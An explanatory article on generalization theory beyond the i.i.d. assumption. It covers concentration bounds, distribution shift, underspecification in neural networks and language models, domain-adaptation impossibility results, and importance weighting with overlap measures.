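# Generalization theory beyond independent and identically distributed data

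## What does the i.i.d. assumption do in a generalization bound?

Generalization theory studies when a rule that a machine learned from past examples will also work on new ones. In the standard setting, supervised learning, a learner receives examples that pair an input (such as a photograph) with a label ("cat"), and chooses a predictor that maps inputs to labels. Nearly all the classical theorems assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every example, including those the predictor meets later, is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) calls this assumption fundamental to statistical machine learning, but it often fails in practice. For example, when a diagnostic model moves to a second hospital with different patients, the theorem that supported its use at the first hospital no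 longer applies. What could replace the assumption depends on how the proofs use it.

### Training error, risk and the gap between them

The learner picks its predictor from a hypothesis class, such as every straight line that divides a plane in two or every setting of a neural network's weights. A loss function scores each prediction. The simplest, 0-1 loss, assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one. The training error is the average loss on the training sample and can be computed from that sample. The risk is the expected loss under a stated distribution; for 0-1 loss, it is the probability of a wrong label on a fresh draw. The risk can't be computed directly because the distribution is unknown. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how far the risk can exceed the training error. It normally holds only with high probability, because any learner may receive an unrepresentative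 sample.

The basic tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent random quantities strays from its expectation. Fix one hypothesis before looking at any data. Its mistakes on N examples form a string of zeros and ones, the average of the string is the training error, and the expectation is the risk. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

P(|training error − risk| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²).

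With 10,000 examples, the chance of a gap of 0.03 or more is about three in a hundred million.

A learner, however, chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data, and this favors hypotheses that fit the data by luck. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye. The effect is large on small samples. A hypothesis that labels by coin flip has about a one in a million chance of getting 20 examples right, so among a million such hypotheses, there is a better than even chance that at least one has zero training error.

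The remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the standard proof. For a class of |H| hypotheses, the chance that any of them has a gap above ε is at most 2|H|·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class has

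|training error − risk| ≤ √[(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N].

With one million hypotheses, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the two logarithms are about 14.5 and 3.0. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.000875, and the square root is about 0.03. So if the chosen hypothesis errs on 5% of the training sample, we can be 95% confident that it errs on at most about 8% of new draws. Because the class size enters through its logarithm, increasing it to one billion raises the bound on the gap between training error and error on new draws only to 0.035. Halving the bound takes four times as much data.

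### Where each half of the assumption enters

The union bound holds for any events, so it requires neither independence nor identical distribution. Hoeffding's inequality needs independence. Averages settle near their expected value because high draws offset low ones, and draws that move together don't offset each other. Suppose the 10,000 examples are 100 photographs, each copied 100 times. The training error then fluctuates like an average of 100 draws, and the formula with N = 100 gives a gap of 0.30. If all 10,000 are copies of a single photograph, every hypothesis has a training error of 0 or 1, whatever its risk.

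Hoeffding's inequality also holds for independent draws from different distributions, whose average concentrates just as tightly around the average of their expectations. The proof of a generalization bound uses identical distribution in its last line, to equate that average expectation with the risk where the model will be used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then works at night. Ten thousand independent daytime images determine the daytime error rate to within 0.03, but they place no bound on the error rate at night. More data can often make up for dependence between draws, but more daytime images don't remove the difference between the daytime and nighttime error rates. Zhao writes the risk under the new distribution as the risk under the training distribution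 plus a term for the change in distribution. Classical theory controls only the sampling error under the training distribution.

### Beyond counting hypotheses

A class with real-valued parameters has infinitely many members, so the count |H| is useless and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces it. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can shatter three points that do not lie on one line, but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. On 10,000 points, a class of VC dimension 3 can produce at most about 167 billion of the 2^10,000 possible labelings, and the union bound can run over these labelings instead of hypotheses. For VC dimension k, the resulting gap is of the order of √(k·ln(N/k)/N). The number of parameters is a poor guide to k, since the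 rule that labels x by the sign of sin(ax) has one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise on typical samples. It is computed by attaching a random sign, plus or minus, to each training example, finding the hypothesis whose mistakes correlate best with the signs, and averaging that correlation over many signs and samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most twice this number plus √(ln(2/δ)/2N), where the square-root term is 0.014 in the running example. A class that can label the sample in every way has a complexity of at least 1/2, so its bound exceeds 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Large neural networks can fit random labels, and Zhao concludes that bounds of this kind that depend only on the architecture are usually too weak to explain why the networks generalize.

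Both proofs depend more on i.i.d. sampling than the finite-class proof does. They compare the training sample with an imaginary second sample from the same distribution and swap examples between the two, which is valid only if the swap leaves all probabilities unchanged.

### How the assumption fails

Data can depart from the i.i.d. assumption in at least six ways. Most of the examples below come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, part of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

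- The inputs change, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same (covariate shift). A classifier of cats and dogs learns from photographs and then meets cartoons.
- The class frequencies change, while the inputs within each class look as they did before (label shift). A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms do not change.
- The labeling rule changes (concept shift). Americans in different regions have different names for the same soft drink.
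- The examples depend on one another. Today's temperature is close to yesterday's, so a year of daily readings carries much less information than 365 independent ones.
- An opponent chooses the data. Spammers learn what a filter catches and write messages unlike any it has met. Theorists often give up on risk in this setting and bound regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight.
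- The task is new. A model that learned to tell cats from dogs must now tell white animals from black ones.

These kinds of shift overlap, and using a model can cause several at once. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender who finds that applicants in Oxfords repay and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants wear Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy, which changes both the inputs and the relation between shoes and repayment. Zhao warns against naming a shift without checking the part that supposedly stays fixed. Calling a shift "covariate shift" means claiming that the labeling rule is stable, and that claim needs its own evidence.

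### Can anyone verify it?

Raginsky and Recht (2026) argue in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* that nobody can verify the i.i.d. assumption "even in principle". In their view, sample sizes, random seeds and the difference in performance between two data sets can be recorded, but the distribution is a theoretical entity, and we only ever observe a finite list of examples. They also object that people use "out-of-distribution" to explain both a model's failure on unfamiliar data and its success, which then counts as transfer.

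Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, note that a single sequence of data cannot show whether it is i.i.d. or merely exchangeable, meaning that every reordering is equally probable. For example, a bag might hold two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it forever. The flips are not independent, since two heads in a row have probability 0.41 instead of 0.25, yet any recorded sequence looks like i.i.d. flips of one coin. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable binary sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, as in this example. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) uses the theorem to extend tests of one hypothesis to the other. This particular ambiguity matters little for a generalization bound, which still holds for further flips of the drawn coin.

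Evidence against the assumption is easier to get than evidence for it. In Saha and Ramdas's test, a gambler starts with one dollar, sees the data in pairs without their order, and bets on the order. If the data are exchangeable, as i.i.d. data are, both orders are equally likely, so no strategy has an expected profit and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. If each binary observation depends on the one before, a gambler who estimates the dependence from earlier data can increase their wealth exponentially. A gambler's failure to make money doesn't confirm anything about data that haven't been collected yet.

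In principle, the i.i.d. assumption can sometimes be tested. Morvai and Weiss constructed a test that eventually settles, with probability one, on the right answer to whether a process is i.i.d., as Yao (2026) recounts in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable*. But their test assumes that the process is stationary (its law does not change over time) and ergodic (long-run averages from one run converge to the true expectations), which is most of what a worried user of a model wants to know. Even under these assumptions, Yao proves that no test can consistently decide whether two processes are independent of each other. Any test that catches every dependence in the limit will, for some independent pair, raise a false alarm with probability close to one half or higher at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

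People can also make part of the assumption true by design. Shuffling a data set makes it exchangeable, though not i.i.d., as *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) points out, and this is why a randomly held-out test set gives a fair estimate of error on the pool it came from. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *We should avoid the assumption of data-generating probability distributions in social settings*, go further and deny that true data-generating distributions exist. They propose reasoning directly about the relevant populations instead. Either way, future cases lie outside the pool, and Raginsky and Recht seem to be right about that.

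### A bound without probability

Their own proposal is to derive the bound first and bring in probability afterwards, if at all. Let S_in be the data in hand, S_out any other finite data set, and L(S, f) the average loss of predictor f on S. A generalization bound then has the form

L(S_out, f) ≤ L(S_in, f) + dissim(S_out, S_in),

where the last term is some measure of how dissimilar the two data sets are. Raginsky and Recht work out this term for particular learning methods. The simplest method fits the training data exactly, using the function of smallest norm (for a linear function, the length of its weight vector). Its training loss is zero, and for squared loss

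L(S_out, f_in) ≤ D²·(‖f_both‖² − ‖f_in‖²).

In this formula, f_in is the smallest function that fits the training data, and f_both is the smallest that fits both data sets. D measures how far from zero a function of norm 1 can be on the new inputs if it is zero on all the training inputs.

D can be computed from the inputs alone, but the other factor in the bound, the increase in the squared norm, depends on unseen labels. In a two-dimensional example, the training set is one input, (1, 0), with label 1, so the smallest-norm linear function that fits it has weights (1, 0). For a new input (0.8, 0.6), this function predicts 0.8, and D is 0.6, the distance from the new input to the line through the origin and the old one. If the true label is 1.1, the smallest-norm function that fits both points has weights (1, 0.5). The squared norm rises by 0.25, and the bound is 0.6² × 0.25 = 0.09, which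 equals the squared error. If the true label is 3.8, D is still 0.6, but the weights become (1, 5) and the bound is 9, which also equals the squared error.

The proof of a generalization bound can leave the i.i.d. assumption until the last step. Suppose that some function f* fits all the data, past and future, and that no input has a norm above R. If the training points are added one at a time, the squared error on each new point is at most R² times the increase in squared norm needed to fit it. These increases sum to at most ‖f*‖², so the average squared error over n points is at most R²‖f*‖²/n, or 0.01 if R = 1, ‖f*‖² = 100 and n = 10,000. The argument up to here uses no probability. I.i.d. sampling then allows the theorist to replace the next point in the list with a fresh test point, which gives a standard bound on expected loss.

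Raginsky and Recht obtain a similar result for support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. For any separable data set, they bound the loss on each point when the machine trains on all the others, averaged over the points. Adding the i.i.d. assumption at the end yields an error bound that matches the best achievable rate. They note that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had the core of this argument in 1974. Rademacher bounds do not convert this way because of the swapping step, and neither do PAC-Bayes bounds, which grow as the data move the learner further from a preference over hypotheses fixed in advance.

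The deterministic form still needs an assumption about the future, and Raginsky and Recht acknowledge that any claim about out-of-sample behavior does. It makes the assumption explicit, so a critic can measure one part (the geometry of the inputs) and dispute the other (that a single function of modest norm fits both old and new data). I.i.d. sampling is one way to argue that the dissimilarity term is small. Without such an argument, the term can be as large as the loss function allows, and a low training error is then compatible with any error on new data.

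## Why can low training error go with any error at all elsewhere?

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example in which training error gives no information about error on new data. A neural network is trained to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel of every training photo is red. It is then given new photos in which that pixel is yellow. Here x is the animal (0 for a cat, 1 for a dog) and y is the color of the pixel (0 for red, 1 for yellow). The rule we want is x. Another rule is x XOR y, which gives the same answer as x when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules are right on every training photo, and a network can represent one almost as easily as the other. On the new photos, x has an error rate of 0% and x XOR y has an error rate of 100%.

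More photos from the training distribution do not help, because data can separate two rules only if the distribution sometimes produces inputs on which they disagree. A yellow pixel has probability zero there, so the two rules have the same training error on every sample and the same risk, and a generalization bound gives the same numbers for both. More photos would help if one training photo in 10,000 had a yellow pixel, since a single such photo is enough to show which rule is wrong. A sample of 10,000 photos would then have a 37% chance of containing none, but a sample of 100,000 would have a chance of only about 0.005%.

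The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem in 1946. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues give, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter, and "bleen" means the reverse. All the evidence that emeralds are green equally supports the claim that they are grue, yet the two claims conflict about their color from 2030 on. Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as needlessly complicated, because which words are complicated depends on the language. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define green as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter. The classifier has the same symmetry. If a network's basic features were y and z = x XOR y, then z would be the simple rule, and the rule we want would be the more complicated z XOR y.

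Nobody seriously expects a real network to fail because of one pixel, but the classical theorems can't explain why it doesn't. Even when the training distribution, test distribution, sample and hypothesis class are fixed, the test error depends on which rules the learning algorithm favors. Aaronson and colleagues propose favoring rules that use few features, which is a further assumption.

### Which pairs of assumptions fail

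A learner often has some information about the new distribution. In domain adaptation, it has labeled examples from the training distribution and unlabeled inputs from the test distribution, such as sorted email from one mailbox and unsorted email from another. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study three assumptions that might make this enough:

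- Covariate shift: each input has the same label probabilities under both distributions.
- Close inputs: any two hypotheses in the class disagree about equally often under both distributions.
- Low joint error: some single hypothesis in the class does well on both distributions.

Covariate shift combined with only one of close inputs and low joint error provably doesn't guarantee low error elsewhere. With either pair of assumptions, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labeling rule satisfies both assumptions and still gives the learner an error rate of at least 50% on at least half of all samples. Close inputs and low joint error are enough together, by a result from 2006, and the learner then only has to minimize its training error. Covariate shift is the most popular of the three assumptions, but it can't replace either of the others and isn't needed when both hold.

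The construction for close inputs is easy to reproduce with whole numbers. The inputs are the numbers from 0 to 999, and each hypothesis is a threshold that labels every number below it 1 and the rest 0. The training distribution is uniform over the odd numbers, and the test distribution is uniform over the even ones. Two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, in which the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one, so their probability of disagreement differs by at most 1/500 between the two distributions. Covariate shift holds trivially because no number occurs in both distributions.

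Now suppose that every odd number has label 0, while the even numbers either all have label 0 or all have label 1. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it can't tell which one it is in. Whatever it predicts for an even number is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its error rates on the even numbers in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. If the even numbers have label 0, the rule "always 0" makes no errors on either distribution. If they have label 1, the smallest joint error of any threshold is 0.998.

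The construction for low joint error is more surprising, because a good hypothesis exists for either choice of test labels. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test inputs all lie in the top 1% of that range. Training labels are 1 below 0.97, 0 between 0.97 and 0.99, and 1 above 0.99. In the top 1%, training and test inputs again alternate on a fine grid, so the test labels could be all 1 or all 0. If they are all 1, the rule "always 1" has a joint error of 2%. If they are all 0, a threshold at 0.97 that predicts 1 below and 0 above has a joint error of 1%.

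A learner that minimizes training error picks the threshold at 0.97, which is perfect on the test inputs if their label is 0 and always wrong if it is 1. A learner that gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the test inputs picks "always 1" instead, so its results are the reverse. Ben-David and colleagues use a similar pair of tasks to show that reweighting can raise the error from 0 to nearly 100% or lower it by the same amount.

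Both constructions keep the training inputs and the test inputs separate, which may seem unfair. Ben-David and colleagues reply that the behavior wouldn't change if the inputs missing from training had a very small probability of appearing there. This is true for samples too small to include those inputs. With enough data, the learner would eventually see their labels, so it matters how much data that takes.

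### How much data overlap requires

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that it can be far too much. Their assumptions look generous. Covariate shift holds, and every input is at least half as likely in training as in the test distribution. The learner even knows that all the test inputs have the same label, so one labeled test example would settle the matter. It has s labeled training examples and t unlabeled test inputs. In the form that Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

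s + t < √[(1 − 2(ε + δ))·|X|],

where |X| is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below 1/2. A 10-by-10 grid of black and white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, a learner would need at least 870 trillion examples.

Suppose that a random half of all inputs have label 1 and the others have label 0. Training inputs come from the whole set, and test inputs come from only one of the halves. The learner can find out which half only if some input appears in both samples, much like a shared birthday in the birthday problem. With a trillion possible inputs and 100,000 draws in each sample, the chance of a shared input is about 1%.

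In real data, nearby inputs usually share a label, but a learner that relies on this can still need a huge number of examples. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a version of the bound for inputs with d features between 0 and 1 and a labeling rule that can't change faster than a rate L. In this version, (L + 1)^d replaces the number of possible inputs in the formula. With L = 9 and only 20 features, the learner still needs about 7.7 billion examples for the same guarantee. Ben-David and Urner also show that in some settings, most of the examples can be unlabeled test inputs, which are often easy to collect, and the learner needs only as many labeled examples as the VC dimension ordinarily requires.

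All these theorems concern the worst case. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) object in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that this gives too much weight to hard but rare tasks. They put a probability distribution over tasks, each consisting of a training distribution, a test distribution and a labeling rule, and study the average error over tasks. The learner with the lowest average error predicts the most probable label for each test input given the data. They also derive a lower bound on any learner's error from the uncertainty that remains about the test labels.

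In the pixel example, suppose x and x XOR y start equally probable. Both predict every label in the training set, so after any number of red-pixel photos they are still equally probable, and no learner can expect an error rate below 50% on yellow-pixel photos. If x starts at 99%, it stays at 99%, and the expected error is 1%. The average case can be much better than the worst case, but here the whole improvement comes from the initial probabilities rather than the data.

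### Identical training, different failures

None of this shows that trained networks learn different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Underspecification differs from the familiar problem in which a misleading feature, such as the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions, improves predictions in training. If that were the only problem, two identically trained models should fail in the same way.

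An epidemic is a simple example. In the standard model, an infected person transmits the disease at rate β and stays infectious for D days, and early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. The early curves are the same, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 4.5% in the second.

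D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural network many times, changing little except the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model with more pretraining. After checking that the copies of each model did equally well on ordinary test data, they stress-tested them on artificially corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

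| Model | Ordinary test set | Pixelated | Altered contrast | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 25.9 (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted images. Two copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of ObjectNet images. Some of that increase is expected, because models that make more errors have more chances to disagree. But the copies' accuracies on ObjectNet varied more than they would have if the errors were randomly distributed.

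The effect also appeared outside image benchmarks. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The evidence for a skin-condition model was weaker, because only one of the four skin types tested showed variation that sampling noise didn't easily explain. One hundred predictors built from five pretraining runs of the language model BERT scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a sentence-similarity task. But the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Among 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, performance on British test data had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with performance on people from other backgrounds.

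The random seed explains only a small part of the loss in the table. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, and their average loss of 56 percentage points is far larger than the spread of 2.4 among them. But changing the seed produces only some of the predictors that fit equally well, so D'Amour and colleagues consider their test conservative.

### Language models with equal loss

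Language models train on so much text that their loss on held-out text is also low. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that even the lowest possible test loss does not determine how these models behave. They trained a small Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: they have as many a's as b's, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in training, and the model's completions of it have no effect on the loss.

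The model still completed 43.7% of such prompts so that the numbers matched. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models, one with helpful additional examples and the other with harmful ones. All three reached the same minimal test loss but followed the matching rule at very different rates. The team also analyzes prompts that are merely very improbable. Given an idealized language model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt, they prove that one can construct another model that lacks this ability but whose predictions are arbitrarily close to the first model's on average.

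The harmful model was built on purpose, so it shows what is possible at equal loss, not what usually happens. *Facts in Stats* (2025), which comes closer to ordinary training, varies which combinations of facts and sentence templates a model sees while keeping each fact and each template about equally frequent. Solutions that work on unseen combinations minimize the training loss at every level of diversity, but diversity affects whether training finds one and how quickly. Similarly, in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), transformers trained on a narrow range of tasks did well on new tasks from that range but failed outside it, while those trained on a wide enough range did well everywhere the experiment tested.

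The random seed matters for language models too. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, as one would expect if data determine a model's behavior only where they are plentiful. Late in training, larger models moved back toward agreement but smaller ones never did, so scale may remove some of the ambiguity left by the data.

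Loss can still be a rough guide to performance elsewhere. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during pretraining. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to do better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. But in three of the five groups of models, some models with similar loss performed differently, and in three groups a model with lower loss sometimes did worse. Fine-tuning supplies data from the new task, so these results are only indirect evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

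Testing a model on one new distribution doesn't show how it will do on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), the same fine-tuned versions of the language model OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and 49.7% on PAWS, which asks whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same. OPT's results on new distributions also varied widely during training, although those of a newer model, OLMo2 32B, did not. Many published experiments could not detect differences between training runs because they used a single fixed random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review in which 24 of 85 language-processing papers did this.

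Testing on held-out data from the training distribution can't distinguish between rules that differ only on inputs missing from that data. Any guarantee for another distribution therefore requires an explicit assumption about how the two distributions are related, and is only as credible as that assumption.

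## How much can be guaranteed if only the inputs or only the class frequencies change?

A shift is easiest to handle when part of the distribution stays fixed. Under covariate shift, that part is the labeling rule, and under label shift, it is the appearance of each class. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) notes that covariate shift can arise when people collect training data for general use or select them with a bias. The example with odd and even numbers showed that a fixed labeling rule alone guarantees nothing, but if the training and test input distributions also overlap enough, a learner can estimate the test risk from training data.

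### Reweighting the training data

Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of input x under the training and test distributions, and let L(x) be a predictor's expected loss on x. Under covariate shift, L(x) is the same for both distributions. So if p(x) is positive wherever q(x) is,

test risk = Σ q(x)·L(x) = Σ p(x)·[q(x)/p(x)]·L(x).

The last sum is the expected value, under the training distribution, of the loss multiplied by the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A learner that knows w can get an unbiased estimate of the test risk by multiplying the loss on each training example by its weight and averaging the results. Importance weighting minimizes this average instead of the plain training error.

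Suppose one region of the input space holds 1% of training inputs and 50% of test inputs. Examples from the region have weight 50, and all others have weight 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51. A predictor that gets half of the region wrong and everything else right has a training error of 0.5%, but its test error is 50 × 0.5% = 25%.

Shimodaira introduced the method in 2000 and proved that weighted maximum likelihood is consistent as the sample grows, but gave no guarantee for finite samples (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022, *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*). Shimodaira also analyzed why weights are sometimes unnecessary. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the argument for log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct label. The true label probabilities have the lowest expected log loss at every input, and therefore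 under every distribution of inputs. If the model class contains them, a learner with enough data finds them without weights. If no model in the class is right at every input, the weights determine where the learned model is wrong.

For example, let y = x², where x can be 0, 1 or 2. In training, 2 occurs 1% of the time, and 0 and 1 are equally common. At test, 2 occurs half of the time, and 0 and 1 a quarter each. The straight line with the lowest squared error in training predicts 2.18 at x = 2, where the true value is 4, and its mean squared error at test is 1.65. The line fitted with weights predicts 3.82 at x = 2, and its test error is 0.18. A learner that can choose any parabola finds y = x² with or without weights.

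### What the weights cost

In the example with the 1% region, a sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 examples from the region that supplies half of the test inputs. The usual measure of the resulting loss of precision is the second moment of the weights, V², the average of w² under the training distribution. Here it is 0.01 × 50² + 0.99 × 0.505², or about 25. Dividing the sample size by V² gives an effective sample size of about 400. For the predictor above, the effective sample size is even smaller, because all its errors have weight 50. The weighted estimate of its test error has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, the same as an estimate from 150 labeled test examples would have.

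Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) put this cost into finite-sample bounds in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. The simplest bound of this kind is for one hypothesis, fixed in advance, with weights of at most B and a loss between 0 and 1. Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes account of the variance, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test risk ≤ weighted training error + √(2V²·ln(1/δ)/n) + 2B·ln(1/δ)/(3n).

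For the 10,000 examples above and 95% confidence, the last two terms are 0.123 and 0.010, so the bound is about 13 percentage points above the estimate. With 10,000 labeled test examples, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound 1.2 points above the estimate. Cortes and colleagues also cover unbounded weights if V² is finite.

V² can be very large even when the shift looks modest. If the inputs follow a bell curve and the test curve is the same but moved by s standard deviations, V² equals exp(s²). This is 2.7 for one standard deviation, 55 for two and about 8,100 for three, so with a shift of three, 10,000 training examples are about as useful as one. Shifting each of 36 independent features by only half a standard deviation gives the same V² as shifting one feature by three. If the test curve has the same center but at least twice the variance, V² is infinite.

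A common remedy is to cap the weights. Hou and Xia (2026), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, simulate two well-separated bell curves and find that capping makes the error of a weighted regression much less variable. Capping also introduces bias. In the region example, a cap of 10 reduces V² from 25 to about 1.3 but also reduces the estimated test error from 25% to 5%.

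For kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth functions, Ma and colleagues prove that suitably capped weights achieve the best possible worst-case error, up to logarithmic factors, whenever V² is finite. For functions with D free parameters, the squared error is of order V²D/n, compared with √(V²D/n) in the earlier analysis by Cortes and colleagues. With V² = 25, D = 4 and n = 10,000, this is 0.01 instead of 0.1. If the weights have an upper limit, the same method is nearly optimal even without using them, and the learner needs to know only that limit to choose the right amount of smoothing.

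Learners rarely know the weights. They can estimate them from unlabeled inputs drawn from both distributions, but this may be the hardest part of the problem. In Ben-David and Urner's construction, the test inputs come from an unknown half of the training inputs, so the weights are 2 on one half and 0 on the other, and V² is only 2. A learner that knew the weights could learn the label that all test inputs share from a single training example with weight 2, but a learner that doesn't know which half the test inputs come from needs hundreds of trillions of examples.

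### Measuring overlap

Ben-David and Urner describe overlap by the weight ratio. This is the smallest value of P(A)/Q(A) over all regions A with positive test probability, where P(A) and Q(A) are the region's probabilities under the training and test distributions. If the regions can be arbitrarily small, the weight ratio is 1 divided by the largest density ratio, or 0.02 in the region example. Under covariate shift, every predictor then satisfies

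test risk ≤ training risk / weight ratio.

For the predictor above, the right-hand side is 0.5%/0.02 = 25%, which equals its test error. A training risk of 0.01% would guarantee a test risk of at most 0.5%, without any weights or test data.

The weight ratio falls to zero if the density ratio is unbounded near even one point. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) propose a finer measure in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*. They consider a ball of radius r around any test input and require

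P(ball) ≥ C·Q(ball)·(r/Δ)^γ,

where C is a positive constant and Δ is the diameter of the input space. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which this holds, and it describes how quickly training data thin out, relative to test data, as the ball shrinks. A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0. If the training inputs fill a six-dimensional space and the test inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface inside it, γ is 6 − 2 = 4, although no density ratio exists. In the opposite direction, from the surface to the whole space, γ is infinite.

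The transfer exponent determines the minimax rate, which is how fast the worst-case error of the best possible method shrinks as data accumulate. Let n_P and n_Q be the numbers of labeled training and test examples, and let d be the dimension of the test inputs. Suppose that the test inputs are spread fairly evenly and that the label probability changes at a limited rate from one input to the next. The excess error, meaning the error rate above that of an ideal classifier, is then of order

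(n_P^[d₀/(d₀ + γ)] + n_Q)^[−(β + 1)/d₀], where d₀ = d + 2.

The number β is larger if fewer test inputs have a label probability close to 50%, where classification is hardest. The term with n_P is the number of test labels that would be as useful as the training labels. The table leaves out constants and assumes d = 2, β = 1 and 10,000 training labels.

| Transfer exponent | Worth in test labels | Excess error, no test labels | Excess error, 1,000 test labels |
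|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0095 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| infinite | 1 | no guarantee | 0.032 |

Test labels therefore help little when γ is 0, but the learner relies on them almost entirely when γ is large. An unweighted nearest-neighbor classifier, which predicts an input's label by majority vote among the closest labeled examples, can reach these rates. Even exact knowledge of both input distributions can't improve the rates, so unlimited unlabeled data can't either. Since γ is unknown in practice, Kpotufe and Martinet also construct a method that requests labels only for test inputs with too few labeled neighbors. If there are enough training labels for the actual value of γ, the method probably requests none.

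A shift that is hard as measured by V² may not be hard as measured by the transfer exponent γ, and vice versa. When the test inputs lie on a surface, V² is undefined but γ is finite. Ma and colleagues point out that V² can be finite while γ is infinite for two bell curves with the same center and different widths.

Recent work extends the theory to less tidy inputs. Real data tend to lie near a surface rather than exactly on it, which Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025) allow for in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*. They estimate a numerical function with smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) near a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space. Training and test data together are then worth

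n_P^[(2s + d)/(2s + D)] + n_Q

test examples. With s = 1, d = 2, D = 6, 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, this is 1,100. Up to a distance of about 0.17 from the surface, in a space where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1, the error is of the same order as on the surface itself. At a distance of 0.3, the squared error rises from about 0.03 to about 0.05, again leaving out constants. Smoothness helps considerably, since with s = 4 the training examples alone are worth 720 test examples instead of 100.

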